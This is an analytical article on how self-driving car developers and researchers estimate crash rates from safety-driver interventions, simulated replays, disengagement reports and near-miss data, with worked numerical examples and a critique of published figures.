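The result of a simulation can depend heavily on how the other driver is assumed to react, as in the only simulated head-on collision. Late at night, a vehicle came towards a Waymo car in the Waymo car's lane. Waymo assumed that the other driver would not have tried to avoid a collision, because the driving suggested someone badly impaired or exhausted, so it kept that vehicle on its recorded path. In the simulation, the Waymo car braked fully and stopped, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 miles per hour.

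Templeton pointed out that Waymo did not reveal how the two vehicles missed each other, and wondered whether the safety driver had swerved or the other driver had turned away. Waymo's assumption suggests an answer. If the other driver's recorded path ran through the spot where the Waymo car would have stopped, he did not turn away in time, and the safety driver must have moved the car out of the way. That makes a collision plausible, but a driver who ignores a car that is moving aside might still react to one that has stopped directly ahead. The assumption counted against Waymo here, because simulating a more alert driver could have removed one of the eight most severe contacts from the record.

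Other contacts were just as sensitive. In one, a driver swerved in front of a Waymo car and braked hard for no apparent reason, and the simulated car touched the other vehicle at a relative speed of 1 mile per hour. A tiny change in either car's braking would have prevented the contact. In another, the Waymo car braked almost to a stop during a left turn, and a vehicle following too fast and too close hit it at 16 miles per hour. Whether they collide, and how hard, depends on the reaction time that Waymo assigned to the driver behind.

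Whether a replay ends in a crash can depend on how quickly the other driver is assumed to react. In a simplified example, a self-driving car is travelling at 15 metres per second (34 miles per hour), with another car 18 metres behind it at the same speed. In the replay, the self-driving car brakes to a stop at 6 metres per second squared, and the driver behind brakes just as hard after a reaction time of *t* seconds. Both cars need the same distance to stop once they start braking, so they collide if the second car travels more than 18 metres before its driver brakes. It travels 15*t* metres in that time, so a reaction time longer than 1.2 seconds leads to a crash. For reaction times between 1.2 and 2 seconds, the impact speed in metres per second is √(2 × 6 × (15*t* − 18)).

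| Reaction time | Illustrative share of drivers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | 35% | Stops 6 metres short |
| 1.0 seconds | 40% | Stops 3 metres short |
| 1.5 seconds | 20% | Hits the car at 16 miles per hour |
| 2.0 seconds | 5% | Hits the car at 27 miles per hour |

With these shares, the conversion probability, meaning the chance that the intervention prevented a crash, is 25%. A model in which every driver reacts in 1.0 seconds predicts no contact, while one in which every driver takes 1.5 seconds predicts contact. Over 20 such events, the two models would count zero and 20 prevented crashes, although the expected number is five. Collecting more events doesn't help, because each model repeats the same error every time.

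The reaction time also affects severity. When one car hits another of equal weight, each car's speed changes by roughly half the impact speed. Waymo expects a front airbag to deploy when that change reaches about 10 miles per hour, so in this example only crashes involving the drivers who react slowest would belong in the airbag row.

Waymo's published counts come from fixed models, which give a single response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues chose these models for simplicity and transparency, and they name probabilities as a possible improvement. They describe the replays as "informative, but not definitive". They acknowledge that some simulated contacts might not have happened because the other person would have behaved differently, and that some apparent misses could have been collisions if the other person had been distracted at the critical moment.

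### Replays that give a probability

*Fractional Collisions* (Roy-Singh, Kolekar and colleagues, 2025) describes a replay method from Nuro, another developer of self-driving systems. The method first identifies who caused the conflict, who has to respond, and when that person could first have noticed the danger. It then simulates many responses with different reaction times and braking, and weights each outcome by how common the response is among human drivers. In one example, a cyclist rides into a driver's path, and the method gives a 20% chance of a crash with injuries, a 30% chance of one with only property damage, and a 50% chance of no crash.

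Adding up these probabilities over many events gives an expected number of crashes. Nuro replayed 250,000 miles of sensor data from its test vehicles with a later software release and found six conflicts caused by the automated system that carried some risk of a crash. They added up to 2.1 expected crashes, including 0.4 expected crashes with injuries. A replay that assumed one fixed response per event could have given any whole number from zero to six.

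Roy-Singh and colleagues also checked their method against real events from the American naturalistic driving study that supplied the human rate of 20.2 crashes per million miles. They reconstructed 17 crashes and 65 near misses, removed the responding driver's actual reaction, and used the method to estimate how many crashes to expect. They considered data from Nuro's own test driving unsuitable for this check because safety drivers react faster than average and disengagements interrupt the part of the scene that matters most.

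The simulation predicted 17.15 crashes, within 1% of the true number. When the team assumed that nobody reacted, it produced 34, about twice the true number. A replay can overcount by this much when other people can't respond to the car.

The close match is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. First, the method got the severity wrong. It predicted 2.1 crashes in the most severe class, which had none, and only 3.2 in the lightest class, which had seven. Second, the predicted total depends on how many near misses the team included. The method gave real crashes an average crash probability of 74% and near misses an average of 7%, so adding near misses raises the prediction but not the number of real crashes. The database held 33 crashes and 497 near misses of the relevant types. Applying the same averages to all of them would predict about 59 crashes, nearly twice the real number.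 That estimate is probably too high, because the team excluded near misses that the filmed driver had caused, and the 65 it chose may have been riskier than the rest. Still, the 1% error applies to the events the team selected and may not hold for others.

In a second test, which used dashboard-camera footage, the method instead predicted too few crashes. It predicted 79, but the footage contained 131 crashes and only 37 near misses. Roy-Singh and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to this unusually high share of crashes. They conclude, reasonably, that predicting a total requires a representative set of near misses, which a log of interventions does not provide.

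The method can also overstate risk in replays of test driving. The other driver stays on the recorded path until the modelled reaction begins, and may even accelerate towards a car that has stopped in the replay. Roy-Singh and colleagues accept this because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a fault. This is sensible for finding faults, but it makes the results less suitable for estimating a crash rate.

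### When the reaction starts

Even with a range of reaction times, analysts must still decide when each reaction begins. In a laboratory, the experimenter knows when the warning light came on, but according to *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023), real traffic conflicts often have no clear moment to "start the clock". If a car in the next lane drifts towards the line, an attentive driver might become concerned at its first sideways movement, when it touches the line, or only when it is clearly coming across.

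UN Regulation No. 157, which European authorities use to approve automated lane-keeping systems, includes two models of a "competent and careful" human driver, and they disagree about whether an intervention prevented a crash. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman tested both models in a 2025 study, which *Driving Behavior and Safety Targets* (Olleja, 2026) summarises. The researchers took 38 real near misses in which another vehicle had cut in, removed the original driver's braking, and let each model drive instead.

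The first model brakes once the other vehicle has moved a set distance sideways. It braked 0.5 seconds later than the real drivers on average and crashed in three of the 38 cases, though the real drivers had avoided crashing in all of them. The second model brakes whenever the two vehicles' projected paths cross, however far ahead. It braked 0.7 seconds earlier than the real drivers and never crashed, but it sometimes braked for movements that a person would ignore. The two models differ by 1.2 seconds on average. In the braking example above, the following car covers the entire 18-metre gap in that time.

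Olleja argues that a model of a careful driver should at least avoid every crash that such drivers avoided in reality. This is a fair standard for a benchmark that a self-driving car has to beat, but the other people in a replay should behave like the whole mixture of people on the road. All 38 drivers avoided a crash, some perhaps by luck, so a realistic model of the general population should crash in a few of those cases. Three crashes would be a serious failure for a model of an ideal driver but might be about right for a model of an ordinary one.

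Assuming faster human reactions can make one test stricter and another more lenient. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes an adjustable reaction time for NIEON, Waymo's simulated attentive driver. It uses a straight-line formula in which the driver responds faster when a conflict develops faster. Raising or lowering the line is similar to choosing a slower or faster group of human drivers, and Waymo uses a slower setting for conflicts with vehicles than for those with pedestrians and cyclists. When NIEON is the benchmark, a faster setting makes the test harder for Waymo's car. If Waymo sped up the drivers around its car in a replay, they would avoid more collisions, so the car would have fewer simulated contacts.

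### Testing models of other road users

A plausible driver model can fail badly when it has to drive. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) fitted a published model to each of 3,279 real lane changes on a busy highway, then put it back in the same situations. It crashed or left the road in 41.7% of them. Newer models are much better, but their errors are still large enough to matter here. The model in *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) reproduces many features of how people brake and steer in emergencies. But in one of its test scenarios it brakes slightly too soon and steers slightly too late, and adjusting its overall sensitivity can't correct both errors.

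Leaving out human reactions is worse. In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) assembled 2,636 traffic scenes in which a self-driving car departs from the original car's path, for example by turning another way or stopping. When everyone else stayed on their recorded paths, the car collided with somebody in 83% of the scenes. This figure does not estimate how often ordinary replays go wrong, because the researchers picked scenes in which others would need to react. But the result shows that recorded paths are of little use once the simulated car does something that affects other people, as it often will after an intervention.

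Standard tests of traffic simulators do not measure this ability. Zhang and colleagues point out that in a leading benchmark, run by Waymo, the simulator controls both the self-driving car and the surrounding traffic, so it can coordinate all the vehicles to avoid collisions. It scores well if the whole scene resembles the recording. But in a replay of an intervention, the car's own software controls the car, and the simulated people have to react to it. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a 2026 survey, reports more generally that models that predict traffic very accurately can behave unsafely or unrealistically when they have to react, and that the field has no agreed definition of a realistic simulation.

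Olleja cites a recent review that found almost no studies checking whether simulated crashes resemble real ones in outcomes such as impact speed or injury risk. In an earlier study, Olleja, Bärgman and Lubbe turned near misses into artificial rear-end crashes by removing the following driver's reaction, and compared them with reconstructions of real crashes in Germany. The artificial crashes left drivers about as little time to react as the real ones did, but the impacts were milder. A simulated emergency braking system also prevented more of the artificial crashes than of the real ones, so a test based on the artificial crashes would have exaggerated the system's benefit.

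A would-have-been accident is also a crash constructed from an event in which nobody crashed. If the same pattern holds, simulated contacts will tend to be milder than the crashes that unsupervised cars would eventually have. This could be one reason Waymo's replays produced no contacts in the two highest severity classes. A simpler reason is that such crashes are rare, and Schwall and colleagues say that 6.1 million miles is too little driving to estimate their frequency.

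*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares reaction times, braking and the sequence of events in generated crashes with those in real crashes, and reports a closer match than competing methods achieve. The same kind of comparison would also suit a replay model. But a model that produces a realistic overall distribution of crashes can still be wrong about a particular driver in a particular situation, and in a count of 29, each verdict changes the total by more than 3%.

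### Who can check the result

Waymo described every type of contact and drew diagrams of the eight most severe events and the three that involved a pedestrian or cyclist. It also invited other researchers to review them. Outsiders can use this material to question Waymo's interpretation. Templeton, for example, suggested that some of the car's manoeuvres, such as slow right turns that tempted drivers to pass on the inside, may have surprised people even where the other driver was legally at fault.

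Nobody outside the company can rerun the events, because the driving software and the models of other road users are proprietary. An outsider cannot, for example, give the driver behind another half-second of reaction time and count how many of the 29 contacts become misses, or how many of the cleared disengagements become contacts. Nuro's study has the same limitation, since its engineers tested their own software with simulations and reaction models that are partly proprietary. This matters even if both companies are honest, because each must make many reasonable choices on its own and knows roughly which ones would make its cars look better.

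Waymo could make its count easier to judge without revealing its software. It could publish the total under several assumed reaction times, to show whether it stays near 29 or moves to, say, 15 or 60. It could also let an independent group replay a random sample of the disengagements, including those Waymo judged would not have led to a crash. Engineers can test part of the method without any crashes by starting a replay at a moment when nobody took over and comparing the simulated path with the car's actual path. This would test the simulation of the car, but not the models of how people react in an emergency.

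The most direct check is to remove the safety driver and compare the number of contacts with the number the replays predicted. By September 2020 Waymo's cars had driven only 65,000 miles without a safety driver, which was too few for this comparison. At the combined rate of real and simulated contacts in Waymo's supervised driving, they would be expected to have about half a contact over that distance. They had one, when another driver rear-ended a Waymo car that was slowing down.

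## Turning a count of interventions into expected crashes

Even a correct verdict on every intervention does not give the rate at which a car would crash alone. Some crashes happen despite the safety driver, and a few may happen because of the takeover. Over a given stretch of testing, the number of crashes to expect without supervision is

*E* = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) + *R* − *T*

- *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the conversion probabilities of the *n* interventions. Only the company, which has the sensor logs and the driving software, can estimate them.
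- *R* is the number of real crashes that occurred while the car was driving itself or just after a takeover. Outsiders can count these in California, where companies must report them.
- *T* is the number of those real crashes that the takeover caused. To find it, the company has to replay each real crash that followed a takeover and check whether the car would have avoided it.

Dividing *E* by the automated miles gives a rate to compare with a human benchmark, as long as every term uses the same definition of a crash.

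Waymo published all the terms for its driving around Phoenix in 2019, which companies rarely do. With a safety driver aboard, the cars had 19 real contacts in 6.1 million miles, and when Schwall and colleagues replayed the takeovers, another 27 ended in contact. Takeovers preceded two of the real contacts, but the replays of those two ended in a worse contact, so *T* is apparently zero. *E* is therefore 27 + 19 − 0 = 46, or 7.5 contacts per million miles. If Waymo's replays are right, this is lower than Templeton's guess of 10 per million for human drivers and much lower than the 20.2 for the filmed drivers.

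Most companies publish a count of disengagements but no replays, and the count alone is compatible with almost any conclusion. Suppose that safety drivers intervene 1,000 times in a million miles. If the average probability that an intervention prevented a crash is 0.1%, we would expect them to have prevented one crash, a tenth of Templeton's human rate. If it is 5%, we would expect 50, five times the human rate. The two rates match at 1%. Crashes that did happen must be added to these figures. Google's cars had 8.7 per million miles, which would bring the total to about 10 at 0.1% and about 59 at 5%.

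### What share of interventions prevented a crash

Published shares vary enormously, mainly because they are shares of different things:

| Simulated contacts | As a share of | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google, 2014–15: 13 | 69 safety interventions | 19% |
| Google, 2014–15: 13 | 341 reportable disengagements | 4% |
| Waymo in Phoenix, 2019 | All disengagements, including routine ones | Under 0.1% |

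The largest share is more than 180 times the smallest, even though all three are for cars from the same project. Most of the gap comes from the thousands of routine disengagements in the Phoenix total, but the software also improved between 2015 and 2019.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the 19% as something like a general rule, under which about one in five reported manual disengagements would have ended in a collision. It also gives 76 disengagements per million miles as the lowest rate that any company achieved in California in 2019. Multiplying that rate by each share in the table gives very different results. The company's cars would have had 14 contacts per million miles at 19%, which is more than Templeton's human rate, three at 4%, and fewer than one per ten million miles at 0.1%. Only the 4% share has the right denominator, because the 76 disengagements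 include every kind of reportable disengagement.

Even the 4% cannot be applied to another year, because the mix of disengagements changes. Waymo (2016) reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles in the year to November 2016. Compared with Google's first report, detected faults fell from 0.64 to 0.07 per thousand miles, while safety interventions fell only from 0.16 to 0.13, so interventions grew from a fifth of the total to about two-thirds. Waymo gave no count of simulated contacts for that year. If 19% of the roughly 80 safety interventions again prevented a contact, that makes about 15 prevented contacts, or 12% of reportable disengagements instead of 4%. On this assumption, the rate of prevented contacts fell by only about a fifth, while the rate of reportable disengagements fell by three-quarters.

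The share of safety interventions that prevented a contact also changed over time, from 13 out of 40 in the first ten months of Google's first report to apparently none out of 29 in the last five. The 19% is an average across both periods. One explanation that fits Google's figures is that engineers fix the most dangerous faults first, which should reduce prevented crashes faster than it reduces interventions. Waymo describes using replays in this way, to pick out the events that need prompt attention. Another explanation that fits is that safety drivers became more cautious and took over more often when nothing was wrong.

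A low share is normal for cautious safety drivers. In *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, Templeton lists what a replay can reveal after a takeover:

- The safety driver was being "paranoid" and there was no problem.
- Another driver had created a tricky situation.
- The car could not make up its mind or held up traffic, but nobody was at risk.
- The car would have done something undesirable but harmless.
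- The car would have done something dangerous, such as weaving out of its lane, with nobody there to hit.
- The car would have touched something, with a severity anywhere from nothing to a fatality.

Only the last outcome adds to *E*. Chance averages out over enough miles, but over a few hundred thousand miles a car with a serious fault can avoid contact every time by chance. This is a reason to publish the dangerous but harmless events alongside the contacts.

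### Faults that the system detects

Google's count of 13 contacts includes none from its 272 handovers for detected faults, so it sets their conversion probability to zero. If 5% of those handovers would have ended in contact without a driver to take over, they would add about 14 contacts and roughly double the count.

The true figure depends on what the car would have done instead. Waymo describes the usual triggers as a loss of communication between the main and back-up driving systems (from a broken wire, for example), odd readings from the sensors that track the car's position and acceleration, and anomalies in the monitoring of steering and braking. Some of these are frightening in a car with no driver. Templeton worries less about software faults. He points out that modern programs check themselves constantly and that other code usually handles whatever the checks find. During testing,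 a company still asks the safety driver to take over as a precaution.

A driverless car needs a fallback for automatic disengagements, such as pulling over or stopping in its lane. If the fallback works, the probability of a crash is close to zero, though a car that stops in a busy lane may still be hit from behind. If the test car relied on its safety driver and had no fallback, its record can't show how well a later car's fallback will work. An ordinary replay can't show this either, because it runs working software on a simulated car with no faults, so engineers would have to simulate the fault as well. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives no rate for converting automatic disengagements into crashes and says it is "less clear" how to compare them.

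The problem shrank at Waymo as the rate of these handovers fell by 89% in 2016. But people based the original comparison with human drivers on Google's first report, and the faults Google left out of that report could matter as much as the contacts it counted.

### Dividing real crashes by disengagements

Outsiders have no replays, so researchers have often used the crashes they can see. In the reports for 2016, nine companies logged 2,578 disengagements, none of which resulted in an accident, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*. Dividing crashes by disengagements would suggest that safety drivers prevented no crashes that year, which is implausible because a successful intervention also ends without a crash.

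The rate of real crashes per disengagement measures how often the safety driver fails to prevent a crash. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 disengagements would have ended in a crash without intervention, and the safety driver prevents 48 of them. The conversion rate is 5%, but only two crashes occur, or 0.2%. If a less skilled safety driver prevented only 30 of the 50, there would be 20 crashes, or 2%, for the same car on the same roads.

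Di, Chen and Talley (2020), in *Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles*, used a ratio that is even further from a conversion rate. They needed a crash rate per encounter between vehicles for a game-theoretic model of liability law, and they used disengagements as a proxy for encounters. Dividing Waymo's 25 collisions by 9,359 disengagements gave 0.0027. The collisions need not have had anything to do with the disengagements, and most probably did not, because other drivers ran into Waymo's cars while the automated system was still engaged. The calculated crash rate would also fall if the car got into trouble more often and the safety driver prevented a crash each time, because disengagements would rise while collisions stayed the same.

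The inputs have problems too. Waymo reported 341 and 124 disengagements in its first two filings, and after that one per 5,600 miles and then one per 11,000. Those figures come to about 1,000 disengagements over the 4.1 million miles it drove in California from 2015 to 2019, so the 9,359 probably include other companies. For human drivers, Di and colleagues divided 69 crashes by 8,295 incidents and printed the result as 0.08, when it is 0.008. The misprint makes human drivers appear to crash 30 times as often per encounter as Waymo's cars, rather than three times as often. Neither figure is strong evidence about safety. The ratio was only a calibration step in a paper about something else, but a reader could easily mistake it for a conversion rate.

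The best-known study of the early filings may contain a similar ratio. Song and colleagues summarise the work of Banerjee and colleagues (2018), who examined 42 crashes from 2014 to 2016 and found that 23% of them involved a disengagement and that 0.8% of disengagements led to a crash. The 0.8% is probably all 42 crashes divided by all disengagements. If it counted only the ten or so crashes that involved a disengagement, there would have been roughly 1,200 disengagements in total, but companies reported more than twice that many for 2016 alone. Counting all 42 crashes gives about 5,250, which is more plausible for the period. Favarò and colleagues (2018), whom Song and colleagues also cite, used filings up to 2017 and found one crash per 178 disengagements, or 0.6%. Whichever crashes these figures include, they don't estimate what would have happened without a safety driver.

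A more elaborate statistical model does not supply the missing information. Khattak, Fontaine and Smith, in *Exploratory investigation of disengagements and crashes in autonomous vehicles under mixed traffic*, sorted events in California into disengagements with a crash, disengagements without one, and crashes without a disengagement. They fitted a nested logit model, which estimates how circumstances shift the odds between related outcomes. Software failures and the actions of other road users made a disengagement without a crash more likely. The cars also disengaged less often as the technology matured. Khattak and colleagues conclude that disengagements help keep these cars safe, which is surely correct for a supervised car.

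The category of disengagements without a crash includes both takeovers that prevented a serious collision and takeovers by nervous safety drivers on empty roads. Separating the two requires knowing what would have happened without the takeover, which the filings do not record. The finding about software failures could mean that those failures are harmless or that safety drivers are good at dealing with them.

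### How the safety driver changes the count

Two identical cars can produce very different intervention records with different people at the wheel. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) divide the errors in these records into false positives, where the person takes over needlessly, and false negatives, where neither the person nor the car notices a danger and luck prevents a crash.

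Needless takeovers raise the number of interventions and lower the average conversion probability. If the replays are accurate, these effects cancel out, because each needless takeover adds zero to *E*. Very early takeovers, however, can make the estimated crash rate too low. Waymo's replays cover only the few seconds after the disengagement, so if a cautious safety driver takes over while a hazard is still some way off, the replay may end before the car reaches it, and Waymo will record no contact. Longer replays do not help much, because the modelled behaviour of other people becomes less reliable with every second.

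Safety drivers intervene less often when they miss hazards, but the full formula can partly correct for this because it also counts real crashes. Suppose that a car misjudges 100 gaps in traffic and each mistake has a 5% chance of ending in a crash. An alert safety driver notices 80 of the mistakes and takes over, preventing about four crashes, while the other 20 cause about one. A less alert driver notices only 40, preventing about two crashes, while the other 60 cause about three. The total is five in both cases. A company that counts only simulated contacts would report four in the first case and two in the second, so the same car would look twice as safe with the less alert driver.

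This could happen gradually in any long test programme. Zhao and colleagues expect safety drivers to get worse at catching problems as the software improves, because a person who rarely has to act pays less attention and trusts the car more. Interventions would then fall partly because the software causes fewer problems and partly because drivers miss more of them.

The data on reaction times do little to confirm or rule this out. Studies of the Californian filings put the average time to take over at 0.83 to 0.87 seconds, and Song and colleagues note that researchers expected it to lengthen as trust grew. At Waymo, it rose only slightly, from 0.84 seconds in the first report to 0.90 in the second. These times are measured from when the car sounds an alarm, so they don't show how quickly a person notices that the car is about to make a mistake when there is no alarm.

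Safety drivers' instructions matter at least as much as their alertness. Waymo told its drivers to take over at any doubt, but another company could tell its drivers to wait until they are sure, to see what the software does. That company would report fewer interventions with a higher conversion probability, and it would probably have more real crashes, since some takeovers would come too late. Training has a similar effect, because a driver who has practised emergency manoeuvres can safely wait longer than a novice and will more often prevent a crash after waiting.

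Manual driving can remove difficult miles from the record. Waymo's fleet drove 635,868 automated miles in 2016 and another 134,047 in manual mode, 17% of the total. Many of the manual miles may have been ordinary, such as trips to and from a test area. But if safety drivers switched to manual before roads that the car handled badly, the automated miles were easier than the trips as a whole. If the car had driven the manual miles itself and crashed five times as often per mile on them, its overall crash rate would have been 70% higher than its rate on the automated miles. This is a serious problem if the launch area includes the stretches that people drove by hand, but not if the company launches only on roads where the car drove itself during the test.

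Takeovers that cause a crash have the opposite effect, because they make the car's record look worse than it should. Song and colleagues analysed 168 Californian crashes, of which 24%, or about 40, involved a disengagement. In 68% of those, the collision was the next event after the disengagement. Some of the takeovers probably came too late, some may have caused the crash, and others made no difference because someone was about to hit the car from behind anyway. The order of events doesn't show which is which, but at most about 40 of the 168 crashes can belong to *T*. Even subtracting all of them would lower the number of real crashes by only about a quarter, far less than the uncertainty in the conversion probabilities.

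Counting crashes also doesn't show when an intervention made a collision milder without preventing it, as happened twice in Phoenix. To capture this, a company needs to calculate *E* separately for each class of severity, as Waymo's table of contacts allows.

### Ranking companies by miles per disengagement

For years, journalists and investors used California's annual disengagement reports to rank self-driving car companies. Philip Koopman has argued that this is worse than uninformative, because a company can improve its rank by making its testing more dangerous. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the metric rewards companies for lowering their disengagement rate rather than for improving safety.

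Suppose two companies each drive a million miles with identical cars, which would crash ten times over that distance if no one intervened. The first company tells its safety drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. They do so 1,000 times and prevent all ten crashes. The second tells its safety drivers to wait and see whether the car can handle the situation. They take over 200 times, prevent eight crashes and are too late for the other two. The second company averages 5,000 miles per disengagement and the first 1,000, so the second looks five times better on this measure even though it is the one that put other people on the road at risk.

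If the next round of funding may depend on the disengagement figure, it is tempting to let the car carry on in a borderline case or decide afterwards that a doubtful takeover was not about safety, even if no manager orders anything reckless. Koopman also notes that better training for safety drivers may produce more disengagements, so a company that made its testing safer could fall in the rankings. He wants regulators to collect evidence on how safe the road testing is, and to leave it to others to judge which company is ahead.

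The figures are still somewhat informative when a company compares itself with its own past. Waymo tested mostly in and around Mountain View in its first two periods and sorted its disengagements in the same way, so the 89% fall in detected faults very likely reflects better hardware and software. The 19% fall in safety interventions is harder to interpret, for the reasons above. Waymo wrote that its objective in testing was "not to minimize disengagements" but to gather as much data as possible while operating safely.

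A company can also easily make its own trend misleading by changing what it counts. Apple reported every kind of disengagement in the first half of 2018, including ordinary software warnings, and then switched to counting only significant ones. Its figures improved greatly, as Templeton noted, but the change in counting could explain this even if the cars drove no better.

Zhao and colleagues make a useful distinction between planning and safety. In earlier work, they fitted reliability growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements. Engineers normally use these models to predict how often a program will fail as its developers find and remove bugs. Zhao and colleagues corrected the models by comparing past forecasts with what happened, which improved their predictions of future disengagements. A company can use such a forecast to decide how many safety drivers to hire or how much testing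 to schedule.

They advise against using it to decide that a car is safe. A falling trend does not mean that every update is an improvement, and a decision to launch concerns the latest version of the software. If that version has a new fault, the model will keep predicting progress until the fault causes problems on the road. They think a trend could support a safety argument if someone could show that each update makes the car more reliable, but they say nobody has yet found a way to show this and that it may be infeasible.

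### Interventions that Tesla owners log

Tesla files no disengagement reports for its supervised driving system, so public counts come from owners who log their own drives on volunteer websites. Owners usually label some disengagements "critical", which roughly means they took over for safety rather than because of a missed turn or an annoying lane change. They usually make this judgment from memory and without a replay.

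The formula requires a conversion probability, and such a log contains nothing that would help estimate it. Suppose owners record one critical disengagement per 500 miles, or 2,000 per million. If the conversion probability is 0.5%, the owners prevented ten crashes per million miles, the same as Templeton's human rate, and if it is 5%, they prevented 100. The log probably also misses many real crashes, since an owner who has just had one may not bother to fill in the form.

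Unlike professional safety drivers, owners have no special training, choose when to switch the system on, and have no shared standard for when to intervene. An owner who dislikes how the car handles a certain junction will drive through it manually, so the log will contain only the junctions that the car handles well. The volunteers are also unlikely to be typical owners. Enthusiasts may excuse a frightening moment that another driver would call critical, which would make the car look safer, while people who log only their bad drives would make it look more dangerous.

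A large change between two software versions may still be informative if the same owners drive the same routes before and after the update. But if the most enthusiastic owners receive a new version first, part of any improvement may come from the change in drivers.

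## Whether near misses predict crashes

A company can use near misses as evidence in two ways. It can treat each one as a prevented crash, which requires the probability that the event would otherwise have ended in a crash. Or it can use near misses to predict how often crashes will happen, without deciding how any particular near miss would have ended. If cars crash about once for every 100 near misses, a fleet with 500 near misses in a million miles should have about five crashes over that distance. This second method requires no replays, and near misses are frequent enough to count within months. But it works only if the ratio of near misses to crashes is the same across settings, and in particular the same for self-driving cars as for human drivers.

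### Heinrich's ratio and traffic conflicts

The idea that near misses predict crashes comes from industrial safety. Herbert Heinrich, who studied accidents at work, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor injuries and 300 unsafe acts. On this theory, a factory that reduces the small events will also reduce the large ones. Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, point out that this requires the small and large events to have the same causes. In their example, a machine injures workers' hands, and objects falling from the roof kill people. Making the machine safer would reduce the hand injuries, which are more frequent, but would not prevent the deaths.

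Traffic engineers have used near misses to estimate crash risk since the late 1960s. Observers stand at a junction and count conflicts, which are events where one road user forces another to brake or swerve to avoid a collision. They can count for a few days instead of waiting years for crashes. In the early studies, observers judged for themselves how serious each conflict was, and they could disagree about the same event.

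Measurements reduce this problem. The best known is time to collision, which Hayward introduced in 1972. It is the time left before two vehicles collide if both keep their present speed and direction. For one car following another, it equals the gap divided by the difference in speed. If a car travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour) is 30 metres behind one travelling at 10, the time to collision is 3 seconds. After two seconds at those speeds, the gap is 10 metres and the time to collision is 1 second. Researchers often count a conflict when the value falls below a threshold such as 1.5 seconds.

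Time to collision can miss obvious danger. It is undefined when a driver follows two metres behind another car at the same speed, because the gap isn't closing. For crossing paths, engineers often use post-encroachment time instead, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and the other reaching it. The usual calculation of time to collision also considers only distance along the road. Li, Anis and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond 1D and oversimplified kinematics*, compared this calculation with a three-dimensional model of how vehicles move. The simple values could be off by 300% when the time to collision was above 1.5 seconds, and by about 20% when it was shorter. Two teams using different calculations could therefore count different numbers of conflicts in the same traffic.

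### The 100-Car study

*The 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, Phase II* (Dingus, Klauer and colleagues, 2006) describes the first large study to record people's crashes and near misses together. In the early 2000s, researchers put cameras and sensors in 100 cars around Washington, DC, and recorded 241 drivers over about two million miles. Software flagged hard braking, swerving and short times to collision. Analysts then watched video of more than 110,000 flagged moments and judged that about 10,500 were real safety events.

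The researchers defined a near-crash as any situation in which someone needed a rapid evasive manoeuvre, close to the limits of the vehicle, to avoid a crash. They recorded 69 crashes with complete data (and 13 without), 761 near-crashes and 8,295 lesser incidents, or about 11 near-crashes for each crash with complete data. They counted any contact as a crash, and 36 of the 69 were light bumps or tyre strikes. Only five involved an injury or an airbag deployment.

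The ratio of near misses to crashes depends heavily on what people count as a near miss. Guo and colleagues cite traffic simulations with about 20,000 conflicts for every real crash. Even with a fixed definition, the ratio in the 100-Car data varies widely between types of event. The table shows how many crashes of each type one would predict from the near-crashes, using the overall ratio of 11 to 1.

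| Conflict with | Near-crashes | Predicted crashes | Actual crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vehicle ahead | 380 | 34 | 15 |
| A vehicle in the next lane | 115 | 10 | 1 |
| A vehicle behind | 70 | 6 | 12 |
| Nobody else (single vehicle) | 48 | 4 | 24 |
| An object in the road | 6 | 0.5 | 9 |

Road conditions also change the ratio of crashes to near-crashes. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, drivers had eight crashes and 334 near-crashes on dry roads. Applying that ratio to the 46 near-crashes on wet, icy or otherwise poor surfaces gives about one crash, but there were seven. A company that tests its fleet in dry weather and launches it in a rainy city could underestimate crashes in the same way.

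Near-crashes and crashes of the same type can also differ in how they happen. Dingus and colleagues found that the car ahead had stopped in all 14 of the rear-end crashes they examined in detail. In 160 of the 293 near-crashes, the largest group, the car ahead was still slowing down. Drivers were apparently good at handling a car that was slowing down and worse at noticing one that had already stopped. A safety programme could therefore eliminate more than half of the near-crashes without preventing any of the 14 crashes.

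### Which way near-crashes mislead

Guo and colleagues asked whether researchers with data on only a few crashes can add near-crashes to find out what makes driving dangerous. They compared how often a risk factor was present before crashes and near-crashes with how often it was present in 17,344 random six-second samples of driving. Drivers were drowsy in 20% of crashes, 13% of near-crashes and 3% of the random samples. The odds of finding a drowsy driver were 7.1 times as high in crashes as in the random samples. When the researchers added near-crashes to the crashes, this odds ratio fell to 4.3.

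The estimates fell for all five factors tested. For poor road surfaces, the estimate fell from 3.1 to 1.6. But the larger sample made the estimates more precise. The 95% confidence interval for drowsiness narrowed from 3.9–12.9 to 3.5–5.4, and driving outside daylight was a statistically significant risk only in the combined data.

Guo and colleagues call the combined estimates conservative, because a factor that looks dangerous in them is at least as dangerous in crashes alone. Underestimating the danger doesn't weaken a researcher's case that drowsiness is a risk, but it can make a developer's car look safer than it is. Drowsiness and wet roads cause more close calls and also make each one harder to escape, and near-crashes mainly show the first effect. If an automated car has a similar weakness, such as slow braking after a late detection, its near misses will understate the problem.

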